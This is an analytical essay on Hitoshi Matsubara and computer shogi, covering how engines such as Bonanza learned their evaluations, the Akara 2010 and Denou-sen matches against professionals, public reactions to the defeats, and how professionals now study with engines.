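# Hitoshi Matsubara on the Denou-sen, professional shogi players and the response to superhuman shogi programs

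## Who Matsubara is and how computer shogi reached professional strength

Hitoshi Matsubara (born in Tokyo in 1959) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher who has worked on computer shogi, the Japanese form of chess, since the late 1970s. In 2010 he helped lead Japanese computer scientists' challenge to the country's professional shogi players. From 2012 to 2017 professionals played programs in a series of public matches, the Denou-sen, which the internet company Dwango ran with the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' organisation. Matsubara commented on those matches as an outside observer. Programs are now stronger than any human player, and he has looked to the professionals' experience for lessons about other occupations.

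Matsubara's first program was for shogi. He wrote it as a student while teaching himself to program in Fortran, and never got it to run properly, he recalled in *人生はゲームだ（前編）* (2023) ("Life is a game, part one"). When he began graduate work, Japanese computer scientists did not accept games as a research subject, so he did his doctorate on image recognition and robots. In 1986 he joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a state research institute, and again worked on images. He kept his shogi research hidden and published nothing on it until he was past thirty. Even then, when he tried to buy shogi books from his research budget, an administrator phoned to question him and made him justify the purchase in writing. The office staff's view was that "Shogi is just a hobby," he recalled in an interview with Acaric, *From the Winter Age of AI, to the Frontier and the Advocacy*.

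Outside Japan, Turing, Shannon, McCarthy, Simon and Newell all worked on chess, as Matsubara (2015) pointed out to a Japanese audience in *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the world?"). He thinks the prejudice against games is why Japan started late in AI and fell behind. He may be right about the late start, but he has a personal stake because the prejudice held him back, and his later account of the field complicates this explanation. In a lecture at the Ministry of Finance, *人間の概念を変える人工知能* ("AI that changes the concept of the human"), Matsubara (2025) said that Japan outspent every other country on AI in the 1980s and failed because the computers of the day were too weak.

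He moved to Future University Hakodate in 2000, to the University of Tokyo in 2020 and to Kyoto Tachibana University in 2024. He has served as president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and vice-president of the Information Processing Society of Japan, and in 2023 he was president of the Computer Shogi Association, which runs the world championship for programs. He wrote few shogi papers of his own because he turned to promoting the field soon after making his work public. He is a strong amateur player, ranked 5-dan. He wanted the programs to win their matches against people, but he also knew the professional players well. In 2006 he had published a book with Yoshiharu Habu, the player he most hoped to see a program face.

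### The game and its professionals

Shogi, like chess, is a game about trapping the enemy king. Unlike in chess, a player who captures a piece keeps it and can later put it back on the board as his own instead of making an ordinary move. The board therefore never empties, and a player typically has about 80 legal moves. Matsubara put the number of possible games at about 10^220, against 10^120 for chess, in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional players versus computer shogi"), his account of the 2010 match, written in about 2011. He concluded that the methods that had worked in chess would not, on their own, beat a Meijin, the holder of one of the game's most prestigious titles.

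A professional player holds a licence from the Japan Shogi Association and makes a living from the game. The professional Kazuki Kimura, in *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on AI"), described the work as playing in tournaments, teaching amateurs and, increasingly, explaining games to an audience. Becoming a professional takes about ten years; Kimura, who started in primary school, needed twelve. Matsubara places the "top professional" above the ordinary professional. The term has no official definition, but Matsubara (2015), in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the end of the computer shogi project"), took it to mean someone who has held several titles, such as Meijin or Ryuo, for some years.

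### How an engine chooses a move

A shogi program, or engine, searches through its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, which measures who stands better, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. In *選手権優勝記* ("Notes on winning the championship"), Yoshimasa Tsuruoka (2010), who wrote the engine Gekisashi, explains the crudest sort of evaluation, which counts 100 points for a pawn and 600 for a gold general, adds up each side's pieces and subtracts one total from the other. How well the pieces work together is much harder to put into numbers. Programmers used to spend much of their time setting those numbers by hand.

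If each position has 80 legal moves, looking *n* moves ahead means examining 80^*n* positions, or about 260 billion for six moves. Engines avoid most of these with alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. At best, this cuts the total to its square root, roughly 8.9^*n*, or about half a million positions for six moves. Kunihito Hoki writes in *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search") that further shortcuts reduce the growth to about 2.2^*n* in theory, but he found that actual thinking time grew more like 3^*n* in the opening and 5^*n* in the endgame.

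According to Matsubara, early chess programs imitated people by considering only a few promising moves. Programmers supplied chess knowledge to select those moves, but it was too limited, and the programs often missed the right one. In the 1970s, programmers gave up the imitation and had the machine examine every legal move. Programs then grew steadily stronger until Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI researchers describe this with the phrase "birds and aeroplanes", because both fly but on different principles. Matsubara uses it to argue that a machine can match human intelligence in function without working the way a human mind works.

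Hoki brought the read-everything approach to the top of computer shogi. He was a theoretical chemist who came across the computer chess literature in 2004, and his engine Bonanza won the world championship in May 2006 at its first attempt. The larger novelty was in the evaluation function, whose numbers Bonanza learned from game records. Hoki took 30,000 professional games and another 30,000 from an internet shogi club. For each position he compared the move the player had chosen with every other legal move. Write ξ(p₀) for the engine's score after the player's move, ξ(pₘ) for its score after some alternative *m*, and *v* for the whole set of adjustable numbers, about 10,000 of them. Leaving aside some terms that keep the numbers within bounds, he looked for the *v* that makes this sum as small as possible:

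J(v) = Σ (over positions) Σ (over alternatives) T[ξ(pₘ, v) − ξ(p₀, v)]

If T is 1 when the difference is positive and 0 when it is negative, J is the count of moves that the engine scores above the player's move. Hoki used a smoothed version of this step function so that he could calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

Tsuruoka resisted the method for years because he was attached to the evaluation function he had built by hand and feared that learning would erase the character of his engine, Gekisashi. He adopted it after Gekisashi won two games and lost five in the 2009 championship final, and he won the title in 2010. He credited the learned evaluation with about 300 of the roughly 400 rating points the engine gained between the two championships. In earlier years, he had considered a gain of 100 points very good.

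The aeroplane comparison holds only partly for shogi, because the programs drew on human games. Hoki's slides include an example that supports it, a position in which professionals concentrated on three candidate moves. Bonanza searched about 100 million positions, spent 43% of them on a rook move that was not among the three, and still chose one of the professionals' candidates. Its search looks nothing like human thought, but the numbers in its evaluation came from human games, and professionals had played most of the useful games. Tsuruoka also used professional games to decide which lines Gekisashi should read deeply, in the hope of reproducing a professional's intuition.

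### From the 2005 rule to the challenge letter

Takenobu Takizawa's group began work on the first shogi program in November 1974. Twenty years later the best programs had only reached amateur 1-dan, as he recounts in the collection by Matsubara, Shiratori and others (2010), *情報処理学会が日本将棋連盟に「コンピュータ将棋」で挑戦状* ("The Information Processing Society challenges the Japan Shogi Association with computer shogi"). After that they gained about a grade every two years. By around 2005 Matsubara could seldom beat them, even though his knowledge of how they worked let him do better against them than most 5-dan players would.

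That same year an engine called TACOS gave the professional Takanori Hashimoto a hard game on even terms. The Association forbade professionals to play computers without its permission, a ban that the technology writer Masuda (2010) dates to that October. Matsubara interprets the ban as a sign that the professionals had begun to see how close the games were becoming.

The Association did permit one game. On 21 March 2007 Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo title, beat Bonanza with two hours allotted to each side. The Japan Times' *Computer no match for the king of shogi* (2007) treated the result as expected, but a note published by JSAP, the Japan Society of Applied Physics, described the game as very close and one that Watanabe could easily have lost. Over the next two years engines began to beat leading amateurs.

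The idea of a formal challenge came up over drinks later in 2007. Matsubara was then on the board of the Information Processing Society, which wanted an event for its fiftieth anniversary in 2010. He, the society's secretary-general and Hideyuki Nakashima, who was a vice-president of the society and the head of Matsubara's university, decided that a joint effort might beat a top professional by then. Matsubara admits that the alcohol contributed to the decision. The society set up a committee with Nakashima as chair and Matsubara as his deputy. They planned to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top professional, ideally Habu, in 2010. Only the first match took place, because the likely sponsor withdrew and the 2008 financial crisis deterred the others.

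On 2 April 2010 the society's officers, wearing academic gowns, delivered a challenge written in formal calligraphy. In it, the society said that after 35 hard years it had a program fit to rival the Meijin. The Association's president, Kunio Yonenaga, replied in a similar style. He professed to admire their nerve and "insolent attitude", and named Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading women's professional, as the first opponent.

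### The Akara match

The computer side entered a system called Akara 2010, named after a Buddhist word for 10^224, which is roughly the number of possible shogi games. It combined four engines, Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS, and chose its moves by vote. Gekisashi, the reigning champion, had 3 points and the others had 2 each. The move with the most points won, and this weighting prevented ties. Gekisashi's move won if the engines split two against two or all proposed different moves, but if no other engine supported it, any two that agreed on another move could outvote it. If the engines still disagreed after a few minutes, they kept searching for up to about eight minutes and voted again.

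*A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, by Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues, reports a test of the voting over 1,000 fast games against Gekisashi. The four engines together won 73%, and the best single engine, Bonanza, won 62%. The system also drew on clusters of more than 100 computers; the machines in the paper's table add up to about 208. Many people complained that this was unfair on one woman, but the clusters "did not strongly influence the move decision". The team had not been able to test most of those machines beforehand, so it gave their votes little weight. The clusters mainly helped to decide how long the system should think.

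Matsubara was also anxious to avoid the unfairness of Kasparov's match with Deep Blue. Kasparov had learned nothing about the machine beforehand, while its makers had all of his games. So the committee explained Akara to Shimizu and lent her the four programs to practise against, although they would run on faster hardware in the match.

The game took place at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010, with three hours for each side and then a minute a move. Committee members had studied Shimizu's games and picked an opening for Akara that leads to early fighting and avoids the slow manoeuvring that engines handled badly. Matsubara conceded that the machine should ideally have chosen it. Tsuruoka, Kaneko and colleagues (2011), in *清水女流王将 vs あから2010* ("Shimizu v. Akara 2010"), reconstructed the rest of Akara's play from the logs. At move 36 Gekisashi proposed a quiet bishop retreat, which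 the professional commentators also thought the natural move, and Bonanza proposed giving up the bishop. GPS Shogi and YSS both proposed a violent knight capture, and their four points were enough to select it. Two moves later Shimizu thought for 53 minutes, which left her less than 40 for the rest of the game.

The turning point came at move 66. For more than four minutes, three engines selected one bishop drop and Gekisashi another. Just before the extended time ran out, Bonanza changed to Gekisashi's move, which turned a six-to-three points deficit for that move into a five-to-four lead. Akara played it, and Shimizu had not foreseen it. She was soon down to a minute a move, and resigned after Akara's move 86. Professionals thought the game had been level, or better for Shimizu, until the endgame, whereas the engines' evaluations had Akara ahead almost throughout. The time limits and human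 preparation of the opening plainly contributed to Akara's win.

Before the match, Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95% chance of winning. He explained afterwards that he meant it was certain to win, but that a researcher cannot say 100%. Privately he put the chance at about 75%, and he raised the figure because he felt that the man in charge should sound confident. One win is not enough to show which figure was more accurate, since both made a win likely. But the 20-point gap is a reason for caution about other forecasts he made while running the project.

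In the same account, Matsubara expected programs to equal the top professionals by 2015 at the latest. The Association may have had a similar date in mind, since Nakashima had reported in May 2010, with some impatience, that it did not intend to have the Meijin play a program for another five years or so. Matsubara was still looking for a sponsor for a second match, but the next public game featured someone else's program. Fujitsu (2012) reported that Bonkras, an engine by one of its researchers, beat Yonenaga in 113 moves in January 2012, in the game that opened the Denou-sen.

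## What the Denou-sen showed, and how people took the defeats

Yonenaga had retired from tournament play in 2003, so his loss to Bonkras left open whether a program could beat active professionals, a question the later rounds settled. The scores below come from the list of games in Takenobu Takizawa's *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史（６）* ("History of the World Computer Shogi Championship, part 6") (2020).

| Round | Human side | Program side | Time each | Program wins | Human wins | Draws |
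|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga (retired) | Bonkras | 3 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| March–April 2013 | Five professionals | Five programs | 4 hours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| March–April 2014 | Five professionals | Five programs | 5 hours | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| March–April 2015 | Five professionals | Five programs | 5 hours | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| April–May 2016 | Takayuki Yamazaki | Ponanza | 8 hours | 2 | 0 | 0 |
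| April–May 2017 | Amahiko Sato, the Meijin | Ponanza | 5 hours | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Over the whole series the programs won 14 games, lost five and drew one. Matsubara's project had no direct part in any of the games. His May 2015 slides date Yonenaga's game to January 2011, but Takizawa and a report at the time on the news site Asiajin both date it to 14 January 2012.

### From a retired champion to active players

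Yonenaga proposed the 2012 match after watching Bonkras win the 2011 championship, and he prepared hard for it. He had a copy of the program to practise against. Bonanza's author told him that engines of the Bonanza family behaved oddly if the second player began with a king move, so he began with one. In a January 2018 lecture, Kimura guessed that Yonenaga also planned to get away from the game records the program had learned from, keep the position closed and wait for the program to start shuffling its pieces. This seemed to work for a while, but then Bonkras broke through. Kimura recalled that the other professionals still could not tell how strong the programs were, because Yonenaga had been retired for so long and had played so strangely.

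The 2013 round was closer than its score suggests. An editor of the physics journal *Bussei Kenkyu* described the games in the May 2013 issue. Koru Abe won the first by targeting a weakness in the program's play. Shin'ichi Sato had the advantage in the second but erred when short of time, and became the first active male professional to lose to a program. In the third, Kohei Funae was far ahead until the program came back with a series of dubious-looking moves. In the fourth, Yasuaki Tsukada got a draw from a hopeless position. He marched his king into the enemy camp, where a king is so hard to trap that the result depends on a count of captured pieces. The program could not judge this kind of position, and Tsukada took its pieces one at a time until he had enough for the draw.

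The fifth game had no such accidents. Hiroyuki Miura, who ranked second in the top class of the professionals' league, played GPS Shogi. Kaneko and Tanaka (2013), two of the program's developers, described the game in *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩* ("Advances in game-tree search using many computers"). GPS Shogi ran on 679 connected computers, 666 of them iMacs from a University of Tokyo teaching building that was closed for the day. Together they examined about 250 million positions a second, and on average the shared search tree already contained the next four moves of the actual game. Professionals who reviewed the game afterwards found no blunder by Miura and thought GPS Shogi had won by playing slightly better moves for long enough.

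After that round Kimura thought that programs and professionals were about level. In 2014 he heard a lecture by Hiroyuki Iida, a former professional whose group had built TACOS. Iida said that a program could start without a rook and still beat the professionals of the day, and Kimura wondered what Iida was talking about. That spring the programs won four games out of five.

One of the 2014 games suggests why professional experience counted for less than the players expected. Shin'ya Sato put his king in the corner behind a wall of golds and silvers, a formation called the anaguma. His opponent, the program Yaneura-o, won with a set-up that professionals had almost given up because they thought it did badly against the anaguma. In *揺れ動くアナロジー* ("Shifting analogies"), the anthropologist Akinori Kubo (2016) reports an explanation from Tetsuro Itodani, who then held the Ryuo title. Against a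 human opponent, a player behind such a wall has less to fear and so makes fewer mistakes than the other player. A program has no fear, so the human has used moves to build the wall without gaining that advantage. If Itodani is right, some of what professionals knew about good shogi applied only to playing other people.

### The handicap match of 2015

The professionals won the 2015 round by three games to two. In his slides of that May, Matsubara acknowledged the win only "for what it is worth" and called the round in effect a handicap match in the professionals' favour. Each program had to run on a single personal computer. The developers also had to hand over their programs several months beforehand, so that the professionals could practise against them, and were not allowed to change them afterwards.

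The ban on changes mattered. Before Miura's game in 2013, a promotional event offered a million yen to anyone who could beat GPS Shogi, and strong amateurs found several weaknesses in its openings. Its developers then retrained the evaluation function with more weight on the opening. Under the 2015 rules, they could not have fixed those weaknesses.

AWAKE, the last of the five programs to play, had a flaw, or "bug" as Matsubara called it, that an amateur had discovered months earlier while playing it in public. AWAKE's developer knew about the flaw but could not repair it. Chikara Akutsu, who had also found it while preparing, steered the game into the position where it appeared. The developer resigned on the program's behalf as soon as it did, partly in protest, although a long fight remained. Matsubara wrote that this was a contest in finding bugs rather than a game of shogi, and wondered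 whether it belonged to software engineering. He added that Akutsu had used means the rules allowed to make sure he won.

In Akutsu's defense, the round was tied at two games all, so his game decided it, and he had not written the rules. Professionals always study the habits of their next opponent. Akara's own team had done the same with Shimizu, and Abe had targeted a program's weak spot in 2013. Lending out the programs also followed Matsubara's own practice in the Akara match. The difference in 2015 was that the developers could not act on what they learned in the meantime, whereas a human player who finds a flaw in his opening can fix it before the next game.

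Matsubara's objection is therefore fair as a comment on the rules, and it limits what the 2015 score can show about strength. But it does not discredit all three human wins. According to his slides, Selene, another losing program, forfeited its game to Takuya Nagase by making an illegal move, so the result does not show who had the better position. The slides list nothing irregular about Shintaro Saito's win over Apery.

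### What it means to have caught up

Matsubara, by then the project's chairman, formally ended it in a declaration that he submitted on 11 September 2015 and the Information Processing Society printed that November. He wrote that programs had caught up with the top professionals and that the project had in effect reached its goal. By "caught up" he meant that a program would probably win more than it lost over many games, not that it would win every time.

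The Denou-sen scores alone could not establish this, as a simple calculation (not one of Matsubara's) shows. If the two sides in 2013 were equal, the four games that weren't drawn could have turned out in 16 equally likely ways. The programs win at least three games in five of these, or nearly a third of the time. Over 2013, 2014 and 2015 together, the programs won nine of 14 decisive games against active professionals, and programs equal to their opponents would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Without 2015, which was a handicap match, the programs won seven of nine, and the figure falls to 9%. That is only weak evidence that the programs were stronger, and by Matsubara's own account none of those opponents was a top professional.

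Matsubara based his main claim on a separate analysis, which he said showed that programs had drawn level with the top professionals "as of February 2015". The article he cites for it, by Yoshiyuki Kotani, appeared in August 2014, so either he had a later analysis in mind or the date is a mistake.

Another study from the same year supports him up to a point. In *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析* ("Shogi champions' ratings and game analysis"), Hiroshi Yamashita (2014), who wrote YSS, tried to measure strength from the moves themselves. He had Bonanza go through some 6,500 games, skipping the first 40 moves and any position that one side had all but won. Whenever a player chose a move that Bonanza thought worse than its own choice, Yamashita recorded how much the evaluation fell, and he averaged these losses over all the moves. Amateurs with known ratings on an internet shogi club gave him the conversion:

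rating = 4620 − 3148 × (average loss per move)

Habu's play in title games was rated 3246, equivalent to an average loss of about 0.44 a move on a scale where capturing a pawn is worth 1.74. His rating was 3347 when a second engine, GPSFish, evaluated the moves. The program NineDayFever was rated about 3800 with either engine. Under the usual rating formula, it would be expected to beat Habu in more than nine games out of ten.

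Yamashita did not believe the program's figure. An engine that evaluates its own games will find no mistakes in them, and it will probably find too few in the games of similar engines. On the server where programs play each other, NineDayFever had a rating of 3316, and Yamashita thought the two scales were roughly comparable. This would make it about Habu's equal, which is not quite enough for Matsubara's definition. The truth probably lay somewhere between the two figures, and programs were improving every year. Looking back over the same period in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI affected the choice of openings in official games"), Noboru Kosaku writes that programs reached the top professionals' level in 2012 and overtook humans in about 2013. So Matsubara was probably right about how strong programs were in 2015, and his earlier forecast that they would reach that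 level by then at the latest looks accurate.

It is debatable whether the project met its goal. It had set out to beat a top professional and had said so in a formal public challenge, but the declaration acknowledges, with regret, that no such match had taken place since the project began. On Matsubara's statistical definition, a single game against Habu would have proved little, but a match can expose weaknesses that an average hides. AWAKE finished third at the world championship in May 2015, yet a month earlier it had lost to Akutsu because of a single weakness in its play. Yamashita had already calculated ratings, but he still ended his paper by hoping to see Habu play a program.

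### The tragedy of Othello

In May 2015 Matsubara thought shogi was about to miss the right moment for such a match. Chess had held its match at about the right time. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, and Matsubara had written after the Akara match that Kasparov was probably still the stronger player and had cracked under pressure in the last game. Othello also waited until 1997 for its match, but by then the best human had no chance and the machine won overwhelmingly. Matsubara calls this the "tragedy of Othello". He expected a "tragedy of shogi" if the top players waited another four or five years before a serious match.

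The alternative he foresaw was that they would never play at all, and people would one day realise that the machines had passed the professionals. He calls this the pass-by strategy (*surū sakusen*), and he suspected that other fields would adopt it too. The professionals were cautious for commercial reasons as well as out of fear. According to Kimura, Yonenaga banned unauthorised games in 2005 partly because a widely reported loss would damage the professionals' standing, but also because he wanted any contest with a machine to be a large event with a paying sponsor, which he eventually got.

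The top players did not avoid the programs entirely. From 2016 the professionals held a tournament, the Eio-sen, to choose their representative, and Amahiko Sato won its second edition while he was also Meijin. In spring 2017 he lost both games to Ponanza, and Kosaku describes the program's play as close to a complete victory. No program had beaten a reigning Meijin before, as the Government of Japan noted in a magazine article the following year. Matsubara had expected such a rout around 2019 or 2020, about two years later than it happened. Sato may not count as a top professional under Matsubara's strict definition, which requires several major titles, because the Eio was not yet a major title, though few people would have wanted to rely on that objection.

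Ponanza's record is also the best evidence from the series that a program had caught up with the professionals. It won all seven of its Denou-sen games between 2013 and 2017, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening against equal opponents. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because Ponanza stands out only in hindsight from about ten programs, but the fact that its last opponent was the Meijin strengthens it.

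Two of the claims Matsubara made in May 2015 were never tested. He said that, with a serious effort, a program could already win more games than it lost against Habu, but Habu never played in the series. He also said that within five or six years no human would be able to win at all. The matches stopped after 2017, and in January 2018 Kimura doubted that anyone would think of challenging a program again.

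### How people took it

The complaints began with Akara. Matsubara had expected people to object to the number of computers, and he answered that professionals are so able that a machine needs all the power it can get. His answer was gracious but beside the point, because the extra computers had hardly affected the moves. He was surprised by another complaint, that four programs had ganged up on one person and that four humans should have been allowed to confer as well. AI researchers find it natural for software to consist of several programs, and he concluded that the public was treating each program as a person. He may be right, but the objection has some force even if the programs are not seen as people, because voting made Akara stronger than any of its four engines alone.

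Reactions grew harsher with the Denou-sen. In his 2015 slides, Matsubara described an uproar that reached well beyond shogi fans, with abuse on the blogs of professionals who had lost and much ill-informed comment in the media. He attributed this to people finding the machines' victories bitter and hard to accept, even though they had known these would come one day. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how common the abuse was. There was plenty of goodwill too. After his own defeat in 2012, Yonenaga reported on Twitter that more than a million people had watched and that 98.9% had liked the programme.

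The explanation itself fits what some of the people involved wrote and said. In 2013 the *Bussei Kenkyu* editor accepted that machines were bound to overtake people in a game with clear rules, but still disliked seeing a human lose to one at thinking. The editor, a physicist, did not feel this way about computer simulations, but was bothered by being unable to check by hand an integral that Mathematica had solved. Kimura, who had more at stake, had hoped not to be picked for the series because it demanded preparation on top of his tournament games. He said that losing such a match makes a player want to vanish. In 2018 he acknowledged that Ponanza might have been ahead of the professionals from an early stage. He had not wanted to admit this at the time, but said that after the Meijin's defeat there was no choice but to accept it.

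Others explained away the defeat by deciding that shogi had never been much of a test. Once a machine has mastered a skill, people start to say that the skill never needed intelligence, which AI researchers call the AI effect. Matsubara thinks people react this way when a machine has caught up with them and is about to overtake them.

He is probably right about the motive, but the conclusion can be reasonable. Kubo points out that whether a machine has surpassed human intelligence depends on what we count as intelligence, and that our view of that changes as we live with machines. If arithmetic counts, pocket calculators surpassed us long ago. Americans in the early twentieth century called vending machines and automatic pilots robots, but hardly anyone would now. Before programs played well, people could sensibly suppose that beating a Meijin required something like a Meijin's mind. Ponanza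 did it by other means, and anyone who therefore considers shogi a poorer measure of intelligence has learned something from the result. Matsubara's comparison of birds and aeroplanes is consistent with that view, but it does not excuse disparaging the players who lost.

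## How professionals live and study with stronger programs

In his account of the Akara match, written while he was still looking for the next opponent, Matsubara described computers as helpers for people and hoped the confrontation would end soon. He wanted programs to help strong players take the game further, help others learn it, and give anyone an enjoyable, evenly matched game. In his slides from May 2015, he called for an early end to the matches and described cooperation as the proper relationship between people and computers. That autumn, in the declaration that closed his project, he wrote that this cooperation was already happening. Professionals were checking their analysis with programs and adopting more and more moves that programs had played first.

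In 2015, Matsubara hoped shogi would continue to thrive, as chess had for more than 15 years after Kasparov's defeat, but he had some concerns. He described chess as a sport of the mind and shogi as a "way" (*michi*), a path that a person follows through life. He did not explain why this difference mattered. Presumably runners lose nothing because cars are faster, but people who follow a master for his insight may lose interest when a program finds better moves.

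In his April 2025 lecture, Matsubara no longer sounded worried. He recalled considerable friction from the late 2000s to the mid-2010s, when players and fans feared for the professionals' dignity and even for the survival of their organisation. He said the friction disappeared once programs had become stronger than the professionals, and that players and fans now study with the programs and get on with them very well.

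### Did the friction end?

The worst dispute over engines came a year after Matsubara declared the contest finished. In October 2016 Hiroyuki Miura, who had lost to GPS Shogi in 2013, was about to play for the Ryuo title. The Association had just announced that from December it would ban smartphones and other electronic devices from official games. A few days later it questioned Miura on suspicion that he had cheated with an engine. "I have never cheated," he told The Asahi Shimbun, adding that he could not play while people doubted him. The Association announced his withdrawal three days before the match and suspended him for the rest of the year. An independent panel then found no evidence that he had cheated.

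The affair does not fit Matsubara's account well, and his lecture leaves it out. He thinks the programs' clear superiority ended the friction, but that superiority is what made the accusation believable. In 2005 nobody would have suspected a title challenger of consulting a program that played worse than he did. But the quarrel was among people and did not turn professionals against engines as a study tool. Matsubara can still say that players stopped resenting the programs, though they now had a reason to distrust each other. Cheating has remained a problem for organisers. In June 2023 NHK reported that the winner of that year's student Meijin tournament, which earns a place in some professional competitions, had been disqualified for using a shogi app during a game.

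Professionals' accounts are more mixed than his. In January 2018 Kimura said that some colleagues rejected engines as improper while others relied on them entirely. He feared that players who relied on the same programs would lose their individuality, and that sponsors might stop paying for human championships. His work as a commentator had changed too. Broadcasts began to show the engine's evaluation during the Denou-sen, so even a viewer who didn't know the rules could see who was ahead. Kimura hated giving an opinion and then learning that the program's evaluation was different. This bothered him less after the Meijin's defeat, because viewers no longer expected a commentator to match the engine. Some viewers complained that the numbers spoiled a close game, and wanted to hear what the human thought.

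Masataka Sugimoto, who taught the champion Sota Fujii, expressed similar unease in a January 2025 interview published in Mitsubishi Electric's *Choose better, not best* (2025). He felt that players were neglecting human experience and intuition, and he was sometimes baffled when they dropped moves he had always believed in and played an engine's choice instead. But he also advised people of his generation to try AI. Neither man sounds hostile to AI, but both describe losses that Matsubara's description of a "very good relationship" leaves out.

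### How players study, and the moves they learned

Kimura explained in his lecture that established opening theory takes both players to a known position, and the next few moves often decide who gets the better game. Professionals used to work on those moves in practice sessions with colleagues and then review them alone. Now most of them use an engine to find a move, and some have given up the sessions altogether. Engines help players who live far from the Association's halls in Tokyo and Osaka, and Kimura thought that someone living abroad could now in principle reach professional strength.

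He had also seen players use engines without improving at all. He thought they accepted the engines' answers without understanding them, much as people who always type forget how to write Chinese characters by hand. He recommended working out a move first, then using the engine to check it.

Matsubara's earliest examples of people learning from programs date from 2013. GPS Shogi played a new move in its win over Miura, and in the fifth game of that year's Meijin title match, the Meijin copied a new move from Ponanza. In 2015, Matsubara cited both moves to dispute two common claims, that only humans can be creative and that a program trained on human games cannot surpass humans. He repeated the argument in a 2018 talk on AI and education, where he said that people had seen only a tiny part of the game and that programs were showing them more of it.

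The examples refute the claim about surpassing humans, but they are less decisive about creativity. When a Meijin adopts an engine's move in a title game, that is good evidence that the move was both new and valuable, and many people would call such an idea creative. Kimura said that engines find these moves among those that a professional's intuition discards. But the rules of shogi define success, so the engine never has to decide what is worth creating. Matsubara accepts something like this limit. In the same 2018 talk, he listed creating new value among the things that are difficult for AI and said that AI has no motivation of its own. He also credited GPS Shogi's win to its new move, although the professionals who reviewed the game attributed the win to slightly better play over many moves.

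### What happened to the openings

The best evidence that engines changed professional play in general is Kosaku's count of the openings in official games from April 2011 to March 2022. Two copied moves would not be enough to show this. The table gives some of his counts, with the five kinds of ranging rook added together. In a ranging-rook opening, a player moves the rook sideways, to the centre or the far side of the board, before attacking. In yagura, both players traditionally build a solid castle of gold and silver generals around the king. In side-pawn capture, a rook takes a pawn on a neighbouring file early in the game.

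| Year from April | All games | Yagura | Side-pawn capture | Ranging rook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,379 | 212 | 284 | 1,233 |
| 2014 | 2,514 | 366 | 361 | 1,151 |
| 2016 | 2,666 | 327 | 377 | 1,100 |
| 2017 | 2,630 | 171 | 222 | 1,207 |
| 2018 | 2,728 | 127 | 169 | 1,221 |
| 2021 | 2,721 | 408 | 94 | 1,093 |

Kosaku found that engines had little influence on professionals before 2015. Most engines still learned from professional games, so they played professional openings. The sharpest change came in 2017. At that May's computer championship, a version of Ponanza twice beat a yagura player with gangi, a formation from the Edo period that professionals had largely abandoned. Gangi leaves the king near the middle, lightly guarded but free to escape to either side. Professionals played it in 23 games in the year to March 2017 and in 120 the following year, mostly after the championship.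 They also took up a castle that they named after elmo, the engine that won the championship.

Matsubara cited the decline of yagura and the return of gangi in 2018, and he was right at the time. Yagura then recovered, and by 2021 professionals were playing it more often than they had before engines influenced their play. (Kosaku's text gives 108 games for the low point in 2018, not 127, but the pattern is the same.) The new yagura is played differently, though, with one player often attacking before either king has reached its castle, as engines often do. Kimura had noticed the same change. For some twenty years professionals had put the king's safety first, but they learned from engines that whoever attacked first often did better, and that a knight could jump forward early even though it can never go back.

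Professionals did not copy everything from the engines. Several strong engines lower their evaluation of a position by 100 to 200 points as soon as a player ranges the rook, and they rarely range it themselves. Professionals still ranged the rook in about 40% of their games in 2021, down from 52% in 2011, but nearly all of the fall came before 2016.

Kosaku suggests that ranging-rook games last longer and so give the player who is slightly behind more chances to profit from a mistake, which people nearly always make and engines seldom do. His figures support the claim about length. Weighted by the number of games, Fujii's games in 2021 without a ranging rook averaged about 105 moves, and his games against it from 2019 to 2021 averaged about 120. Kosaku does not show that the extra moves produce more comebacks, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. Sugimoto, a ranging-rook specialist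 himself, gave a simpler reason. He said that many professionals choose what they believe in over the engine's "best" move, though he allowed that this might be professional pride.

### Fujii, and whether professionals have improved

Matsubara's favourite example of the new relationship between professionals and programs is Fujii, who turned professional in October 2016 at 14 and won his first 29 games. In 2018 Matsubara called him an "AI native". He argued that young players usually lack experience of the opening and middle game, but that Fujii had gained it by playing against programs, and that his moves matched theirs unusually often.

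Takatsu, Takada and Hirata (2019) measured that agreement in *複数の将棋AIからみた藤井聡太の将棋の特徴* ("Features of Sota Fujii's shogi as seen by several shogi AIs"). They ran three engines on 150 of his games, with a minute for each move. In most months, his moves matched the first choice of the two stronger engines between 55% and 65% of the time. With the much weaker Bonanza, the figure was most often between 45% and 55%. This is what one would expect if Fujii had learned from modern engines, but also if he simply played well, since stronger engines find better moves. In one popular opening, the bishop exchange, he won 33 games and lost five even though he often played a move that the engines rated slightly below their first choice. He was also gifted at solving checkmate problems, a skill with no obvious connection to sparring with programs. He finished 13th in the top division of a national solving contest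 at eight and won it at 12.

In his 2025 lecture Matsubara went through a title game between Fujii and Takuya Nagase to show how such players use their preparation. Both had studied the opening with engines, and for 75 moves they followed a known line. Engines had more or less established that Fujii, who had moved first, would win if the line continued, so Nagase had to leave it somewhere. He left it with an edge pawn move that he had studied and hoped Fujii had not. At move 80 Nagase dropped a knight that attacked a silver and threatened to take it with check. Most players would have moved the silver, but Fujii left it, dropped a lance to start his own attack, and won. Matsubara imagined that Nagase was shocked, because everything had gone as Nagase intended until he found himself in a lost position.

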